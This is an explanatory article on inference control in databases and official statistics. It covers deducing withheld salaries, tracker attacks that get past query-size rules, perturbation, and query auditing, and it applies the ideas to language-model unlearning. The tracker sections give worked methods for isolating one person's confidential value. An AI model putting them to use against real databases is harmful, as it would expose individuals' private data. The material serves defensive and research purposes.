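# Inference control in databases and statistics, and what it implies for removing knowledge from language models

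## Hiding a fact that other facts imply

Inference control is the part of database security and official statistics that deals with secrets people can work out from other data. A hospital or census office may restrict access to a value, but a reader may still be able to calculate or estimate it from figures the same institution publishes. Statistical offices call the field statistical disclosure control, while computer scientists, who took it up around 1970, speak of the inference problem. *Data Security*, a survey of technical safeguards, distinguishes four kinds. Access controls determine who may read which data; flow controls govern how values pass from one data set to another; encryption hides data in transit or in storage; and inference controls stop people from deducing confidential information by combining the answers to questions they were allowed to ask. Developers of language models,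 the programs behind chatbots, now face a related difficulty when they try to make a model lose a particular piece of knowledge.

### Four salaries

Lipton and Wong (1984), in *Lower Level Inference Control in Statistical Database Systems*, illustrate the problem with a database of four people.

| Name | Sex | Profession | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalton | F | Engineer | 36 |
| Jones | M | Programmer | 20 |
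| Rankin | M | Engineer | 18 |
| Smith | F | Programmer | 26 |

The data holder withholds the salary column and leaves the other columns open. It then publishes three statistics: the four salaries add up to 100, the men earn 19 on average, and the programmers earn 23 on average. Each figure covers at least two people, so none of them appears to reveal anyone's salary.

Each initial below stands for that person's salary. There are two men and two programmers, so the published figures give three equations: D + J + R + S = 100, J + R = 38, and J + S = 46. Rankin therefore earns 38 − J and Smith earns 46 − J. Substituting these into the first equation gives D + J + (38 − J) + (46 − J) = 100, so D = 16 + J. Dalton earns exactly 16 more than Jones, although no published figure compares the two. Dalton earns at least 16, because Jones's salary cannot be negative. Jones earns at most 38, because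 otherwise Rankin's salary would be negative, so Dalton earns at most 54. Lipton and Wong get the same range by linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest and smallest values a quantity can take under linear constraints.

Given only the total, Dalton could have anywhere between 0 and 100. Adding the men's average shows that the two women have 62 together, so she has at most 62. The programmers' average then narrows her range to between 16 and 54.

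How much a fourth figure would reveal depends entirely on which one it is. The women's average, 31, adds nothing, since anyone can subtract 38 from 100 and halve the result. The engineers' average is redundant in the same way. But suppose the data holder releases the total for everybody who is a man or an engineer, which is 74. That group takes in three of the four people, and the figure exposes all four: Smith, the only person outside the group, must earn 26, so Jones earns 20, Rankin 18 and Dalton 36. Large groups are no protection in themselves. (Someone who picks such a group on purpose, to get at an answer the system would refuse, is using a tracker.)

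### Degrees of disclosure

If the data holder had published the average salary of women engineers, the figure would have been Dalton's salary. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure and Disclosure-Avoidance Techniques* (1978), a study by officials of several US agencies, calls this direct disclosure. Disclosure is indirect when the reader has to combine figures by algebra or logic. In one of the report's examples, an industry of five companies has sales of $200 million, and four of those companies make up a sub-industry with sales of $150 million. The fifth company's sales are unpublished, but a reader can subtract to find that they are $50 million.

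Computer scientists call a successful deduction of this kind a compromise of the database. The compromise is exact if it reveals the value and partial if it only narrows the possibilities, so learning that Dalton's salary is between 16 and 54 is a partial compromise. *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases* (Adam and Wortmann, 1989) gives an example with a yes-or-no fact, in which a hospital gives researchers only counts of patients. A researcher knows that Mr X is a 42-year-old man who works for a company called ABC. They ask how many patients fit that description, and the answer is one. They then ask how many patients fit the description and have a diagnosis of schizophrenia. If the answer is one again, they have learned his diagnosis, and if it is zero, they have ruled out schizophrenia, which Adam and Wortmann count as a partial compromise.

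Definitions differ considerably on how narrow a range must be to count as a disclosure. The statistician Tore Dalenius, whose wording the 1978 report adopted, held that a disclosure has happened whenever a release lets someone determine a value more accurately than they could have without it. By that standard, the total of 100 alone already disclosed something about Dalton. The report concluded that no agency should aim for zero disclosure, because doing so would end a large proportion of all releases. Adam and Wortmann let the database administrator decide how precise an estimate may become before it counts as a compromise. That seems more useful for someone who has to run a system, though the administrator still faces the hard decision of where to set the threshold.

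All of these cases are deductions, so their conclusions must be true if the figures are correct and the assumptions hold. A probabilistic inference can be wrong even then. Another table in the 1978 report shows that 230 of the 260 people who draw a benefit in one county have a monthly income above $2,000, so a stranger who guesses that a particular recipient there has an income above that amount will be right about 88% of the time. Lipton and Wong describe a security manager who finds that the car a person drives correlates strongly with salary in similar populations, and therefore has to withhold the car column as well.

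Statistical offices mostly do not try to prevent inferences of this sort. In *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control*, Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2025) give two reasons: people use statistics to learn how variables are related, and predictions based on group behaviour are often poor guides to an individual. The first reason is hard to dispute, but the second is an empirical claim that becomes weaker as the correlations get stronger.

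### What the reader already knows

The range from 16 to 54 depends on the assumption that nobody earns a negative salary, which the data holder never published. Without that assumption, the three figures put no limit on Dalton's salary. This is outside knowledge, which Adam and Wortmann call "supplementary knowledge" and define as whatever a user has learned from a source other than the system.

A reader with a little outside knowledge can infer much more from published figures. Suppose someone knows that no one in the firm earns less than 15. Since Rankin must earn at least 15, Jones can earn at most 23, and the possible range for Dalton's salary narrows from 16–54 to 31–39. Even without knowing the minimum, Jones can use his own salary of 20 and the published figures to work out exactly what all three colleagues earn. The 1978 report has a similar case from a benefits programme, in which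 36 recipients in one state receive $190 a month on average. Anyone who learns from the programme's rules that $190 is the maximum payment can conclude that every recipient gets exactly that amount. If the maximum were $192, the same average would still show that nobody receives less than $120.

The data holder cannot take back any of this knowledge and usually cannot find out who has it. Adam and Wortmann observe that a control works better the more it accounts for what each user knows. They are surely right, but few data holders could account for that.

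### Two kinds of database

The salary and hospital count examples come from the study of statistical databases, which answer questions about groups and are meant to reveal nothing about individuals. The other main setting is the multilevel secure database, of the kind armed forces use. There, each entry has a security level, and users may read individual entries at or below their own clearance. Suppose a payroll system classifies salaries as secret but leaves names and ranks open. If pay depends on rank alone, anyone with a copy of the pay scale can work out the secret salaries without adding or subtracting anything. Access control stops users from reading a secret directly but not from inferring it, a gap that Chen's *The inference problem in multilevel secure databases* also traces through data mining and web applications. A path from facts a person may have to a fact they may not is called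 an inference channel.

Statistical agencies faced this problem before computer scientists studied it. In 1963, according to a passage Adam and Wortmann quote, the US Census Bureau reportedly gave the American Medical Association a statistical list of 188 Illinois doctors, broken down so finely by specialty and area that readers could identify individuals. Shlomo (2021), in *Statistical Disclosure Control and Developments in Formal Privacy*, recounts that public objections to censuses were growing in Europe at the time, and that the Netherlands held its last traditional census in 1971. Computer scientists began working on the problem after Hoffman and Miller explained in 1970 how to extract a personal dossier from a statistical data bank. During the same decade, the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Dalenius worked on definitions, while Dobkin, Jones and Lipton, in *Secure Databases*, examined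 how hard it is to protect a database from someone who asks a series of questions. Denning and Schlorer (1983), in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, write that until the late 1970s every control anyone could think of seemed easy to get around, was too restrictive to be useful, or required too much computation. By 1983 they saw workable compromises in schemes that combined simple restrictions with added noise. Work on multilevel databases increased in the late 1980s, and Ashby, Jajodia and Smith, in *NCSC Technical Report*, later examined the inference problem for the US National Computer Security Center. From the mid-2000s, ideas from cryptography reshaped the statistical side of the field and produced differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect what gets published.

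Lipton and Wong also identified three conditions a data holder would need to meet to treat inference as an ordinary matter of access control. The system must have a catalogue of all its data objects, the security manager must know every dependency between them, and no withheld object may depend on a released one. A payroll database might meet these conditions, with effort.

### Facts inside a language model

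A language model does not come close to meeting them. It is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to each word, or fragment of a word, that might come next. Developers train it by running it over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusting the parameters slightly to make the words that actually came next more probable. To write an answer, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the training text often mentions the capital of France, the model ends up giving "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is", and in that sense it holds the fact.

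Modern language models have billions of parameters. Many of them contribute to any one prediction, and each contributes to many others, so a model has no equivalent of a database row for France that an engineer could delete. Researchers have had some success in finding the parts of a network that matter most for a given fact, but nobody has a full list of the facts a model contains, let alone a list of which facts follow from which.

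Developers still have two main ways of removing knowledge. One is to filter the training data, which means searching it for the unwanted material before training and dropping the documents that contain it. This is clean in principle, since the model is never trained on those documents. But if the filter misses a document, correcting the mistake may require another training run, and a filter that looks for statements of a fact will let through documents that only imply it.

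The alternative, unlearning, starts from a model that already exists. The developer puts together a forget set, which holds examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, which holds examples of what it should keep, and then trains the model further on both. A simple recipe adjusts the parameters to make this quantity as small as possible:

(error on the retain set) − λ × (error on the forget set)

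The minus sign means that training raises the error on the forget set while keeping the error on the retain set low. The positive number λ sets how strongly training raises the forget-set error. The formula doesn't limit how large that error can grow, so raising it too strongly can wreck the model, and many methods replace the forget-set term with something gentler. The usual test is much the same for all these methods: the model should now fail on the forget set and still do well on the retain set.

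The four salaries show what a test like that can miss. Suppose a model has learned from its training text the three published figures, Jones's salary of 20, and a sentence saying that Dalton earns 36. The developer puts the sentence about Dalton in the forget set and the rest in the retain set, and the unlearning works perfectly, so the model can no longer recall Dalton's salary. But it will still give the total, the two averages and Jones's salary, from which anyone can work out that Dalton earns 16 + 20 = 36. A model that can reason through a few lines of algebra may do so itself. The figures the developer chose to retain are supporting facts for the one removed, and recovering it from them is rederivation. Unlearning that blocks recall but still allows rederivation is superficial; deep unlearning would have to prevent both.

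Removing a fact can achieve something even if its supporting facts remain. Without Jones's salary, the other figures show only that Dalton's is between 16 and 54, and a person who wanted the exact number would have to find Jones's salary elsewhere. Lipton and Wong also allow a data holder to release facts that imply a secret if working it out would take an exponentially growing amount of computation, which is why an encrypted message can be sent openly. But a model's failure to recall a fact doesn't show that the removal succeeded, because it may still be possible to infer the fact from others. Jones never had access to the salary column, yet he could work out Dalton's salary on the day the averages came out.

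## How trackers isolate one record with permitted queries

In the four-salary example, the data holder chose which figures to publish. Many statistical databases let users choose instead. A researcher types in a condition, such as "women professors", and the system returns a count or total for everyone who meets it. Anyone who knows enough about a person can then write a condition that only that person meets. The obvious defence is to refuse a query when its query set is too small.

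In *The Tracker* (1979), Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed that this defence almost always fails. Their example is an invented college of twelve people, with salaries in thousands of dollars and political contributions in dollars.

| Name | Sex | Department | Position | Salary | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | M | Computer science | Professor | 20 | 50 |
| Baker | M | Mathematics | Professor | 15 | 100 |
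| Cook | F | Mathematics | Professor | 25 | 200 |
| Dodd | F | Computer science | Professor | 15 | 50 |
| Engel | M | Statistics | Professor | 18 | 0 |
| Flynn | F | Statistics | Professor | 22 | 150 |
| Grady | M | Computer science | Administrator | 10 | 20 |
| Hayes | M | Mathematics | Professor | 18 | 500 |
| Irons | F | Computer science | Student | 3 | 10 |
| Jones | M | Statistics | Administrator | 20 | 15 |
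| Knapp | F | Mathematics | Professor | 25 | 100 |
| Lord | M | Computer science | Student | 3 | 0 |

### Why the rule needs two limits

Suppose a user knows that Dodd is a woman and a professor of computer science. Without a minimum size for query sets, the user could learn her salary from two counts, as the researcher learned Mr X's diagnosis in the hospital example. The first count would show that there is only one female computer science professor, and the second that one such professor earns 15. A minimum size would block both queries.

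But the user could get the same result from very large groups. All twelve people earn 194 in total, and everyone except the women professors of computer science earns 179. The difference, 15, is Dodd's salary. The rule therefore needs an upper limit as well. If the database holds n records and the minimum is k, the system answers a query only when

k ≤ number of records in the query set ≤ n − k

With n = 12 and k = 2, users can ask about groups of 2 to 10 people.

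A minimum of two is weak even without a tracker. The rule allows a query for the total earnings of the two women in computer science, which is 18. Irons, who earns 3, can subtract her own earnings to learn that Dodd earns 15. Denning and Schlorer point out that a data holder can treat totals for two people as sensitive for this reason. Raising k would block this query, but trackers work for much larger values of k.

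### Trackers for one person

Jan Schlorer, of the University of Ulm, had already found a way around the size rule, which Denning and colleagues call the individual tracker. The user splits what they know about the target into two parts. For Dodd, let A be "woman" and B be "professor of computer science". The tracker is the condition "A and not B", which covers the women who are not professors of computer science. There are five women and four of them meet the tracker condition, so both groups are large enough to query. The women earn 90 and the four earn 75, which leaves 15 for Dodd. In general,

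q(A and B) = q(A) − q(A and not B)

where q stands for any count or sum. The same subtraction applied to counts gives 5 − 4 = 1, which confirms that only one person fits the description.

Schlorer's original method used only counts, so the user had to guess a salary and test it. To test 25, they ask how many women either meet the tracker condition or earn 25. The answer is four, the same as for the tracker alone, so Dodd does not earn 25. When they try 15, the answer rises to five, so Dodd earns 15. Jacob Palme's method avoids the guessing by using sums.

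A size rule would not protect Mr X from the same trick. In Adam and Wortmann's example, the researcher counts the women in the hospital database, then counts everyone who is either a woman or a 42-year-old man at ABC. If the second count is one higher, Mr X is the only man who fits. The researcher then repeats the second count with schizophrenia added to the man's description. The count stays the same if Mr X has the diagnosis and falls by one if he doesn't.

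The women in this attack serve only to pad the query set. Any group known to exclude the target will work, provided the system answers queries about the group both with and without the target. Denning and Schlorer call such a group a union tracker. In their example, a table of 165 records has one cell with a single person and another with seven. The user asks for the count of the two cells together, gets 8, and subtracts 7 to find that the first cell contains one person.

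All these methods need a description that fits only one person. If the user knew only that Dodd was a woman in computer science, the guess of 15 would produce a count of one, but the person counted could be either Dodd or Irons.

### A tracker for everyone

Each target needs its own individual tracker. Denning and colleagues found that a single condition, which they call a general tracker, can often serve for the whole database. The only requirement is that it cover between 2k and n − 2k records. With n = 12 and k = 2, that means 4 to 8 people. There are seven men, so "male" is a general tracker.

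To find Dodd's salary, the user first adds the men's total salary to the women's, 104 + 90 = 194. Next they ask for the total for everyone who is a man or a woman professor of computer science, which is 119. Then they ask for the total for everyone who is a woman or a woman professor of computer science, which is the women's total, 90. The last two totals together include everyone once except Dodd, who is included twice, so her salary is 119 + 90 − 194 = 15.

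Writing C for the forbidden condition and T for the tracker, the calculation is

q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − q(T) − q(not T)

The limits on the tracker's size guarantee that the system answers all four queries. If C is too small to query, it has fewer than k records, so adding it to T, which has at most n − 2k, gives a total below n − k. The same reasoning applies to "not T", which also has between 2k and n − 2k records.

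If C is too large, the user finds the answer for everyone outside C and subtracts it from the total. For instance, the men and the professors together make up eleven people, one more than the rule allows, and only Irons is outside that group. The user learns with the tracker that she contributed $10, and subtracts this from the total of $1,195 to find that the eleven contributed $1,185.

Once the user has the overall total, working out the answer to each new small forbidden query takes just two more permitted queries. Denning and colleagues say that a general tracker requires no prior knowledge of anyone in the database. That is true of the arithmetic, but to attach the 15 to Dodd, a user must still know that she is a woman professor of computer science.

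### Raising the minimum

A larger k leaves less room for trackers. For a database of twelve records, the limits are as follows.

| k | Group sizes the system answers | Size of a general tracker | Sizes of the two groups in a double tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 4 to 8 | 2 to 8, and 4 to 10 |
| 3 | 3 to 9 | 6 | 3 to 6, and 6 to 9 |
| 4 | 4 to 8 | none | 4, and 8 |
| 5 | 5 to 7 | none | none |

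General trackers are impossible once k exceeds a quarter of n. A double tracker extends the attack to a third of n by using two conditions, T and U, where everyone who meets T also meets U. T must cover between k and n − 2k records, and U between 2k and n − k. When C is too small to query, the formula is

q(C) = [q(C or T) − q(T)] + [q(U) − q(U and not (C and T))]

The first bracket gives the part of C outside T, and the second gives the part inside T, which may itself be too small to query directly. If C is above the upper limit, the user again works with the records outside C.

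With k = 4, the mathematicians can serve as T and the professors as U. The four mathematicians contributed $900, or $950 with Dodd included, so the first bracket is $50. Dodd is not a mathematician, so the second bracket is $1,150 − $1,150 = $0, and her contribution is therefore $50.

Within these size limits, an attack on any target is guaranteed to exist, but a particular target may be exposed outside them too. If k = 5, the system answers only queries about five, six or seven people. Five people in the college are either statisticians or students, and they earn 66 in total. Adding women professors of computer science makes six people and a total of 81, so Dodd's salary is again the difference, 15. Denning and colleagues did not establish whether a uniform method exists for k between a third and a half of n, but they report that individual trackers usually exist even near the upper end.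 A database with limits that tight would have little statistical use.

### How easily users can find one

The paper gives a simple condition that guarantees a general tracker exists. Each record belongs to exactly one class, and users can tell the classes apart. If there are at least 2k + 1 classes and n is at least 4k, some combination of classes is a general tracker.

The proof begins by selecting 4k records, with at least one from each class. The selection contains at least 2k + 1 classes, whose sizes within it add up to 4k. Denning and colleagues prove that some of these sizes must add up to exactly 2k, so a condition that picks out those classes matches 2k of the selected records. In the full database, the condition can also match up to n − 4k unselected records. It therefore matches between 2k and n − 2k records in total, which is within the limits for a general tracker. A similar argument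 produces a double tracker when there are 2k + 1 classes and n is at least 3k.

In the college, salary alone provides seven classes, which is enough for a general tracker even when k = 3, since the six people earning 3, 15 or 18 form one. Having fewer classes doesn't necessarily make a database safe. With eight records and k = 2, a general tracker must cover exactly four records. Two classes of four records each can provide one, but four classes of one, one, one and five records can't, because no combination of them adds up to four.

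Real populations tend to have many classes. Denning and colleagues cite a medical database in which Schlorer found that ten or fewer characteristics were enough to identify 98 of 100 randomly chosen records. Someone who knew ten characteristics of a patient could look for an individual tracker by dividing them in different ways, with only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets to try.

Denning and colleagues cite a calculation by Schlorer that often more than 99% of the possible query sets qualify as general trackers, if each value of an attribute is equally common. Simple counting makes this plausible. If users could tell apart all the members of a twelve-person database, they could form 4,095 non-empty groups, of which 3,498, or 85%, would have between four and eight members. In larger databases with a small k, nearly all groups fall in the allowed range. Most of these groups would need long and peculiar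 descriptions, so the percentage is a poor guide to how often the short conditions people actually type would qualify. But a condition as short as "male" works whenever the sexes are roughly balanced and k is comfortably below a quarter of n. Denning and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had definitively studied how hard trackers are to find in real databases.

### Exact answers or complete secrecy

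Denning and colleagues conclude that a database cannot both keep individual records completely secret and give exact statistics for arbitrary subsets of the population. This is trivially true if a subset can be a single person. The size rule withholds answers about very small and very large groups to avoid this conflict, but if a general tracker exists, the remaining answers determine all the withheld ones. The diversity that guarantees a tracker also makes a database interesting to researchers, so the databases most worth querying are among the easiest to compromise.

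The argument assumes that the records don't change during the attack and that the system accepts or rejects each query by size alone. Under those assumptions, it seems decisive. A data holder has to stop giving exact answers or stop letting users define whatever groups they like, and the proposed remedies do one or the other.

One remedy is to restrict the form of queries. Several trackers rely on "or" and "not", so the system might accept only conditions joined by "and". This does not help by itself, because users can do the missing operations by adding and subtracting. With k = 2, four permitted queries are enough to expose Dodd:

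- women professors earn 87
- women professors of mathematics earn 50
- everyone in statistics earns 60
- the men in statistics earn 38

The last two figures show that Flynn, the only woman in statistics, earns 22. The first two show that Dodd and Flynn together earn 37, so Dodd earns 15.

Denning and Schlorer still saw a use for the restriction. With simpler queries, a system can check the sizes of other groups that a query implies. It could refuse the query about men in statistics, for example, because the answer would help isolate the department's one woman. A query with m conditions implies about 2ᵐ such groups. Denning and Schlorer say that this check usually, but not always, guarantees security.

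Partitioning the data gives stronger protection. The data holder divides the records into fixed groups, and users can query only whole groups or combinations of them. Adding and subtracting the results can isolate one group at most. But useful queries often cut across the groups. If the data holder pairs Dodd with Irons, the system can no longer give a total for professors or for students, since either would separate the pair. Irons could also subtract her own salary from the pair's total to find Dodd's, so the groups should be larger, but larger groups rule out more queries. Adam and Wortmann report that the information loss can exceed 50% in sparse databases, where many combinations of characteristics fit few people or none. The data holder may also have to redraw the groups whenever people join or leave.

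### Sampling the query set

In *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries* (1980), Denning proposed allowing flexible queries but returning approximate answers. When a user submits a condition, the system finds every matching record and includes each one in the calculation with probability p. Someone who asks about all the women therefore gets a figure based on most of them, without knowing which ones. The system estimates the true count by dividing the sampled count by p. An encryption-like function of the record and the query's wording determines whether the record is sampled, so repeating a query word for word returns the same answer.

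For a group of size s, the typical relative error in a count is

√((1 − p) / (p × s))

If p is 15/16, the error is about 2.6% for a group of 100 and 1% for a group of 667. Larger groups have smaller percentage errors, which is what a researcher wants. But the absolute error grows, from about 2.6 people in a group of 100 to almost 6 in a group of 500. A tracker attack looks for a difference of one person between two large counts, and errors of this size hide that difference.

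Denning tested this on simulated databases with p = 15/16, making 50 attacks on each with trackers that covered about half the records. The average error in the target's estimated frequency was 222% for 100 records, 448% for 500 and 759% for 1,000. Her text gives different percentages from her table, but the table's figures agree with the error formula. Estimates of averages were off by 442% to 589%.

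The protection has two weaknesses. With p = 15/16, a query that matches one person will usually include that person in the sample, so the system still needs a minimum group size. Users can also ask the same question in different words, such as by adding "or a pregnant man", which changes the sample without changing the group. Averaging the answers gradually removes the error. To estimate a count to within one person with 95% confidence, a user needs roughly

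15 × ((1 − p) / p) × s

differently worded queries. For a group of 100, that is about 100 queries if p is 15/16 and 1,500 if p is a half. Estimating a salary is harder. Using a tracker that covers half of a 20,000-record database, Denning calculates that someone would need over 85,300 estimates to get a fairly typical salary to within 10%, even at p = 15/16.

That would deter a person typing queries by hand, but Denning recognised that a computer could generate them. She suggested making the sample depend on the records in the group, so that rewording the condition would not change the sample. A user could still split the women into those under 20 and those 20 or over, add the two answers, and repeat this with other divisions. Random sampling defeats ordinary trackers with a modest loss of accuracy, but it does not establish how many approximate answers a system can safely give. Later theorems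 on noise address that question.

### Adam and Wortmann's verdict

In their 1989 survey, Adam and Wortmann described a consensus that getting around the size rule was simple and took little effort. They looked for a better way to protect online databases whose records change, which they considered the hardest case, and compared four methods in detail, none of which provides exact answers.

| Method | What the system does | Main drawbacks |
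|---|---|---|
| Random sample queries | Calculates each answer from a sample of the query set | Equivalent queries can give different answers; very small groups are at risk |
| Varying output perturbation | Adds changing but correlated errors to the values behind each answer | Inconsistent answers; more vulnerable to outside knowledge; hard to explain to users |
| Fixed perturbation of numbers | Adds a lasting random error to each stored value | Can bias results; may produce a negative salary |
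| Fixed perturbation of yes-or-no facts | Reverses each stored answer with a fixed probability | Suited to only one confidential attribute |

They rated the last method the most secure, followed by varying output perturbation and then random sample queries. The top-rated method adapts a survey technique that Stanley Warner devised in 1965. Suppose 20 of 100 patients have a drug addiction, and the system keeps each stored answer with probability 0.8 and reverses it otherwise. On average, 16 of the 20 patients with an addiction and 16 of the other 80 will then be recorded as "yes". A researcher who knows the probability can use that total of 32 to estimate the original 20.

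Adam and Wortmann are right that, under their definition, users cannot compromise this method, since a stored "yes" never proves that a patient has an addiction. But in this example, half of the patients with a stored "yes" do have one. Someone who discovers that a patient's stored answer is "yes" can therefore raise their estimate of the chance that the patient has an addiction from 20% to 50%, which Dalenius would have called a disclosure.

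They concluded that no single method prevented both exact and partial disclosure. A few could prevent exact disclosure while letting an administrator control how precisely users could estimate a confidential value. They recommended combining methods and, like the 1978 federal report, advised against trying to eliminate disclosure altogether. They thought it was too early to dismiss auditing, in which the system checks each new query against all the user's earlier ones, despite their doubts about the resources it would require.

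## Query auditing and the information in a refusal

The size rule applies to each query separately, which is why trackers get past it. An auditor keeps a log of a user's questions and the answers, and works out what someone could deduce from all of them together. Dobkin and colleagues saw this need to consider earlier queries as a basic difference between protecting a database and protecting files. An operating system can allow or refuse each request to open a file independently, but whether a query is safe depends on what the user has already learned.

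Shmatikov's university lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, distinguish two versions of the task. An offline auditor checks whether a finished list of queries and answers gave anything away. An online auditor takes queries one at a time and decides whether to answer or refuse each one. An offline auditor can be used online by adding the next answer to the log, running the check, and refusing if the check finds a problem. In 2005 Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim showed that a user may learn something from such a refusal.

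### Limiting the overlap between queries

A tracker compares two large, nearly identical groups, so a data holder might forbid such pairs. Dobkin and colleagues studied a system that gives the total for any k records a user picks, as long as no two queries share more than r records.

Suppose the twelve-person college lets users total the salaries of any three people, but no two queries may share more than one person. A user can still work out Dodd's salary with five queries.

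| People in the query | Total salary |
|---|---|
| Adams, Baker, Cook | 60 |
| Engel, Flynn, Grady | 50 |
| Adams, Engel, Dodd | 53 |
| Baker, Flynn, Dodd | 52 |
| Cook, Grady, Dodd | 50 |

The last three totals add up to 155. They include everyone in the first two queries once and Dodd three times, so her salary is (155 − 110) / 3 = 15. In general, when queries may share only one record, this method needs 2k − 1 queries and a database of at least k² − k + 1 records.

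Dobkin and colleagues also proved a lower limit. If the user already knows l of the values, a compromise takes at least

1 + (k − l − 1) / r

queries. To isolate one person's value, everyone else in the calculation has to cancel out, so each of them must appear in at least two queries unless the user knows their value already. The first query brings in k people, and each later query can repeat at most r of them.

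If each query covers 100 people and any two queries share at most one person, a user with no prior knowledge needs at least 100 queries to work out someone's value, and 199 are enough if the database is large. The same argument shows that such a user cannot compromise a database of fewer than 5,050 records under these limits, because it has too few people for everyone else's values to cancel out. But a user who already knows 50 of the values might need only 50 queries, and one who knows 99 can find the hundredth with a single query.

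A data holder who limits both the overlap and the number of queries gets a guarantee, at least against users whose prior knowledge is limited, but makes the database much less useful. Four of the college's five women are professors, so an overlap limit of one would stop a researcher from getting totals for both women and professors. Switching to another statistic doesn't help much. If a system gives only the median of k distinct values, without saying whose it is, Dobkin and colleagues show that about 1.5 × k queries will determine somebody's value in any database with at least k + 2 records.

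Overlap limits block many harmless queries because overlap is only a crude proxy for disclosure. An auditor can instead check directly whether the answers determine anyone's value.

### Auditing sums

The direct check for sums uses linear algebra. Suppose three people have salaries x₁, x₂ and x₃, and a user has learned that x₁ + x₂ = 30 and x₂ + x₃ = 50. The auditor stores each query as a row, with a 1 for every person it covers and a 0 for everyone else.

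| Query | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50 |

It then simplifies the rows by adding and subtracting them, as in solving simultaneous equations by hand. Subtracting the second row from the first gives 1, 0, −1 and a total of −20, which means person 1 earns 20 less than person 3. Every simplified row still involves two people, so nobody's salary can be worked out.

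The user now asks for x₁ + x₃, which is 40. The new row is 1, 0, 1. Subtracting the simplified first row leaves 0, 0, 2 and a total of 60, so person 3 earns 30, which means person 2 earns 20 and person 1 earns 10. Each query covers two people, and any two of the queries are safe together, but all three reveal what everyone earns. An online auditor would therefore refuse the third.

Francis Chin and Gultekin Ozsoyoglu built this test into a system called Audit Expert in the early 1980s. Its rule, which Li, Wang and colleagues describe in *Auditing Interval-Based Inference*, is that a person's value is exposed exactly when at least one simplified row has exactly one nonzero entry. In a database of n records, checking a new query takes a number of steps at most proportional to n², which is on the order of a million for a thousand records.

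The auditor decides without using the totals. It would refuse the third query whatever the three people earned, because the groups alone determine whether the equations have a unique solution. The refusal therefore reveals nothing about their earnings.

Even a perfect auditor eventually runs out of safe answers, though. Any n independent totals determine all n values, so the auditor can release at most n − 1 answers that a user couldn't have calculated from earlier ones. For the three-person database, the limit is two. If the user had first asked for the total of all three salaries, the auditor would have had to refuse every pair after that, since subtracting a pair's total from the full total gives the third person's salary.

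### When the values have limits

Chin and Ozsoyoglu's test assumes that a value could be any number. Real values usually have limits, and the test can then pass answers that narrow a value to a small range. In an example from Li and colleagues, car models A and C have combined sales of 200, and A and B have combined sales of 4,200. The test passes both totals. But sales cannot be negative, so A sold at most 200 and B sold between 4,000 and 4,200. Any estimate in that range is within 5% of B's true sales.

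An auditor can catch this by calculating the smallest and largest possible value for each person, using the linear programming that gave the range for Dalton's salary. This needs two calculations per record. Li and colleagues put the running time for m queries at up to m × n^5.5 steps with a standard algorithm, against m × n² for Audit Expert, which checks only for exact values. By those formulas, checking ranges takes about ten million times as many steps for a database of 100 records. Faster solvers would help, but checking ranges would still take much more computation.

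Yes/no data are worse. Let w, x, y and z stand for four patients, with 1 for a patient who has a certain diagnosis and 0 for one who doesn't. Shmatikov gives three answers:

- w + x + y = 1
- y + z = 1
- x + z = 1

If the values could be any numbers, the equations would have infinitely many solutions. The last two equations show that x equals y, so the first becomes w + 2x = 1, which has a solution for every x. The linear test would therefore have approved all three answers. But the values must be 0 or 1, and x cannot be 1 because w would then be −1. So x and y are 0, and the other two patients have the diagnosis.

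The obvious remedy is to try every combination of zeros and ones that fits the answers, but 50 patients have more than a quadrillion combinations. Jon Kleinberg, Christos Papadimitriou and Prabhakar Raghavan proved that no fast method is likely to work in every case. Jonsson and Krokhin (2008) describe this result in *Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases* as a proof that deciding whether a set of sums fixes any yes/no value is coNP-complete. If nobody is exposed, a short proof can show it by listing, for each person, a set of values that fits all the answers but reverses that person's status. Finding such a proof, or establishing that none exists, is as hard as any problem in a large class for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. Jonsson and Krokhin show that the problem remains this hard even when the question is about one chosen person,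 every query covers three people and every answer is one.

This applies to the worst case, and Li and colleagues point out that practical solvers can often handle such problems anyway. Some restricted queries are also easy to audit. For example, if records have a fixed order, such as by age, and every query covers consecutive records, the auditor can check whole-number data quickly.

Another option is to settle for a cautious test. Shmatikov describes one by Kleinberg and colleagues that requires each patient with the diagnosis to have a partner without it, and every query to include both partners or neither. Swapping the partners' values would then leave every answer unchanged, so no user can tell which of them has the diagnosis. The test is quick and never approves a harmful set of answers, but it rejects some harmless ones.

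The auditor has to look at the patients' actual diagnoses to pair them. Shmatikov explains why something like this seems unavoidable with yes/no data. Any count could reveal individual diagnoses, since a count of two in a group of two shows that both people have the diagnosis. An auditor that refused every query whose answer might reveal a diagnosis would refuse them all, so it is natural to look at the real answer first.

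### How refusals leak

Queries for maximums show especially clearly the danger of looking at the true answer before deciding whether to refuse. The upper limit on a person's value is the smallest answer among the queries that include them. Suppose the maximum for persons 1 and 2 is 9, and the maximum for persons 1 and 3 is 4. Person 1 has at most 4, so person 2 must have 9. In general, a person's value is exposed if they are the only one in some query whose value could equal the answer.

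Machanavajjhala (2012), in *Simulatability*, applies this to five values whose maximum is 10. A user who knows this maximum asks for the maximum of the first four values, which is 8. Answering would reveal that the fifth value is 10, so the auditor refuses.

The user can work out why the auditor refused. The maximum of the first four values cannot be more than 10. If it had been exactly 10, the auditor would have answered, because the answer would not have revealed any individual's value. Since it refused, the maximum of those four must be below 10, and the fifth value must be 10. The refusal therefore reveals the value the auditor was meant to protect, although it doesn't reveal that the maximum of the other four is 8.

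In an example that Shmatikov credits to Nissim, a user learns that three values add up to 15 and then asks for the largest. The auditor refuses. The answer would reveal anyone's value only if all three were equal, so the user can infer from the refusal that each is 5.

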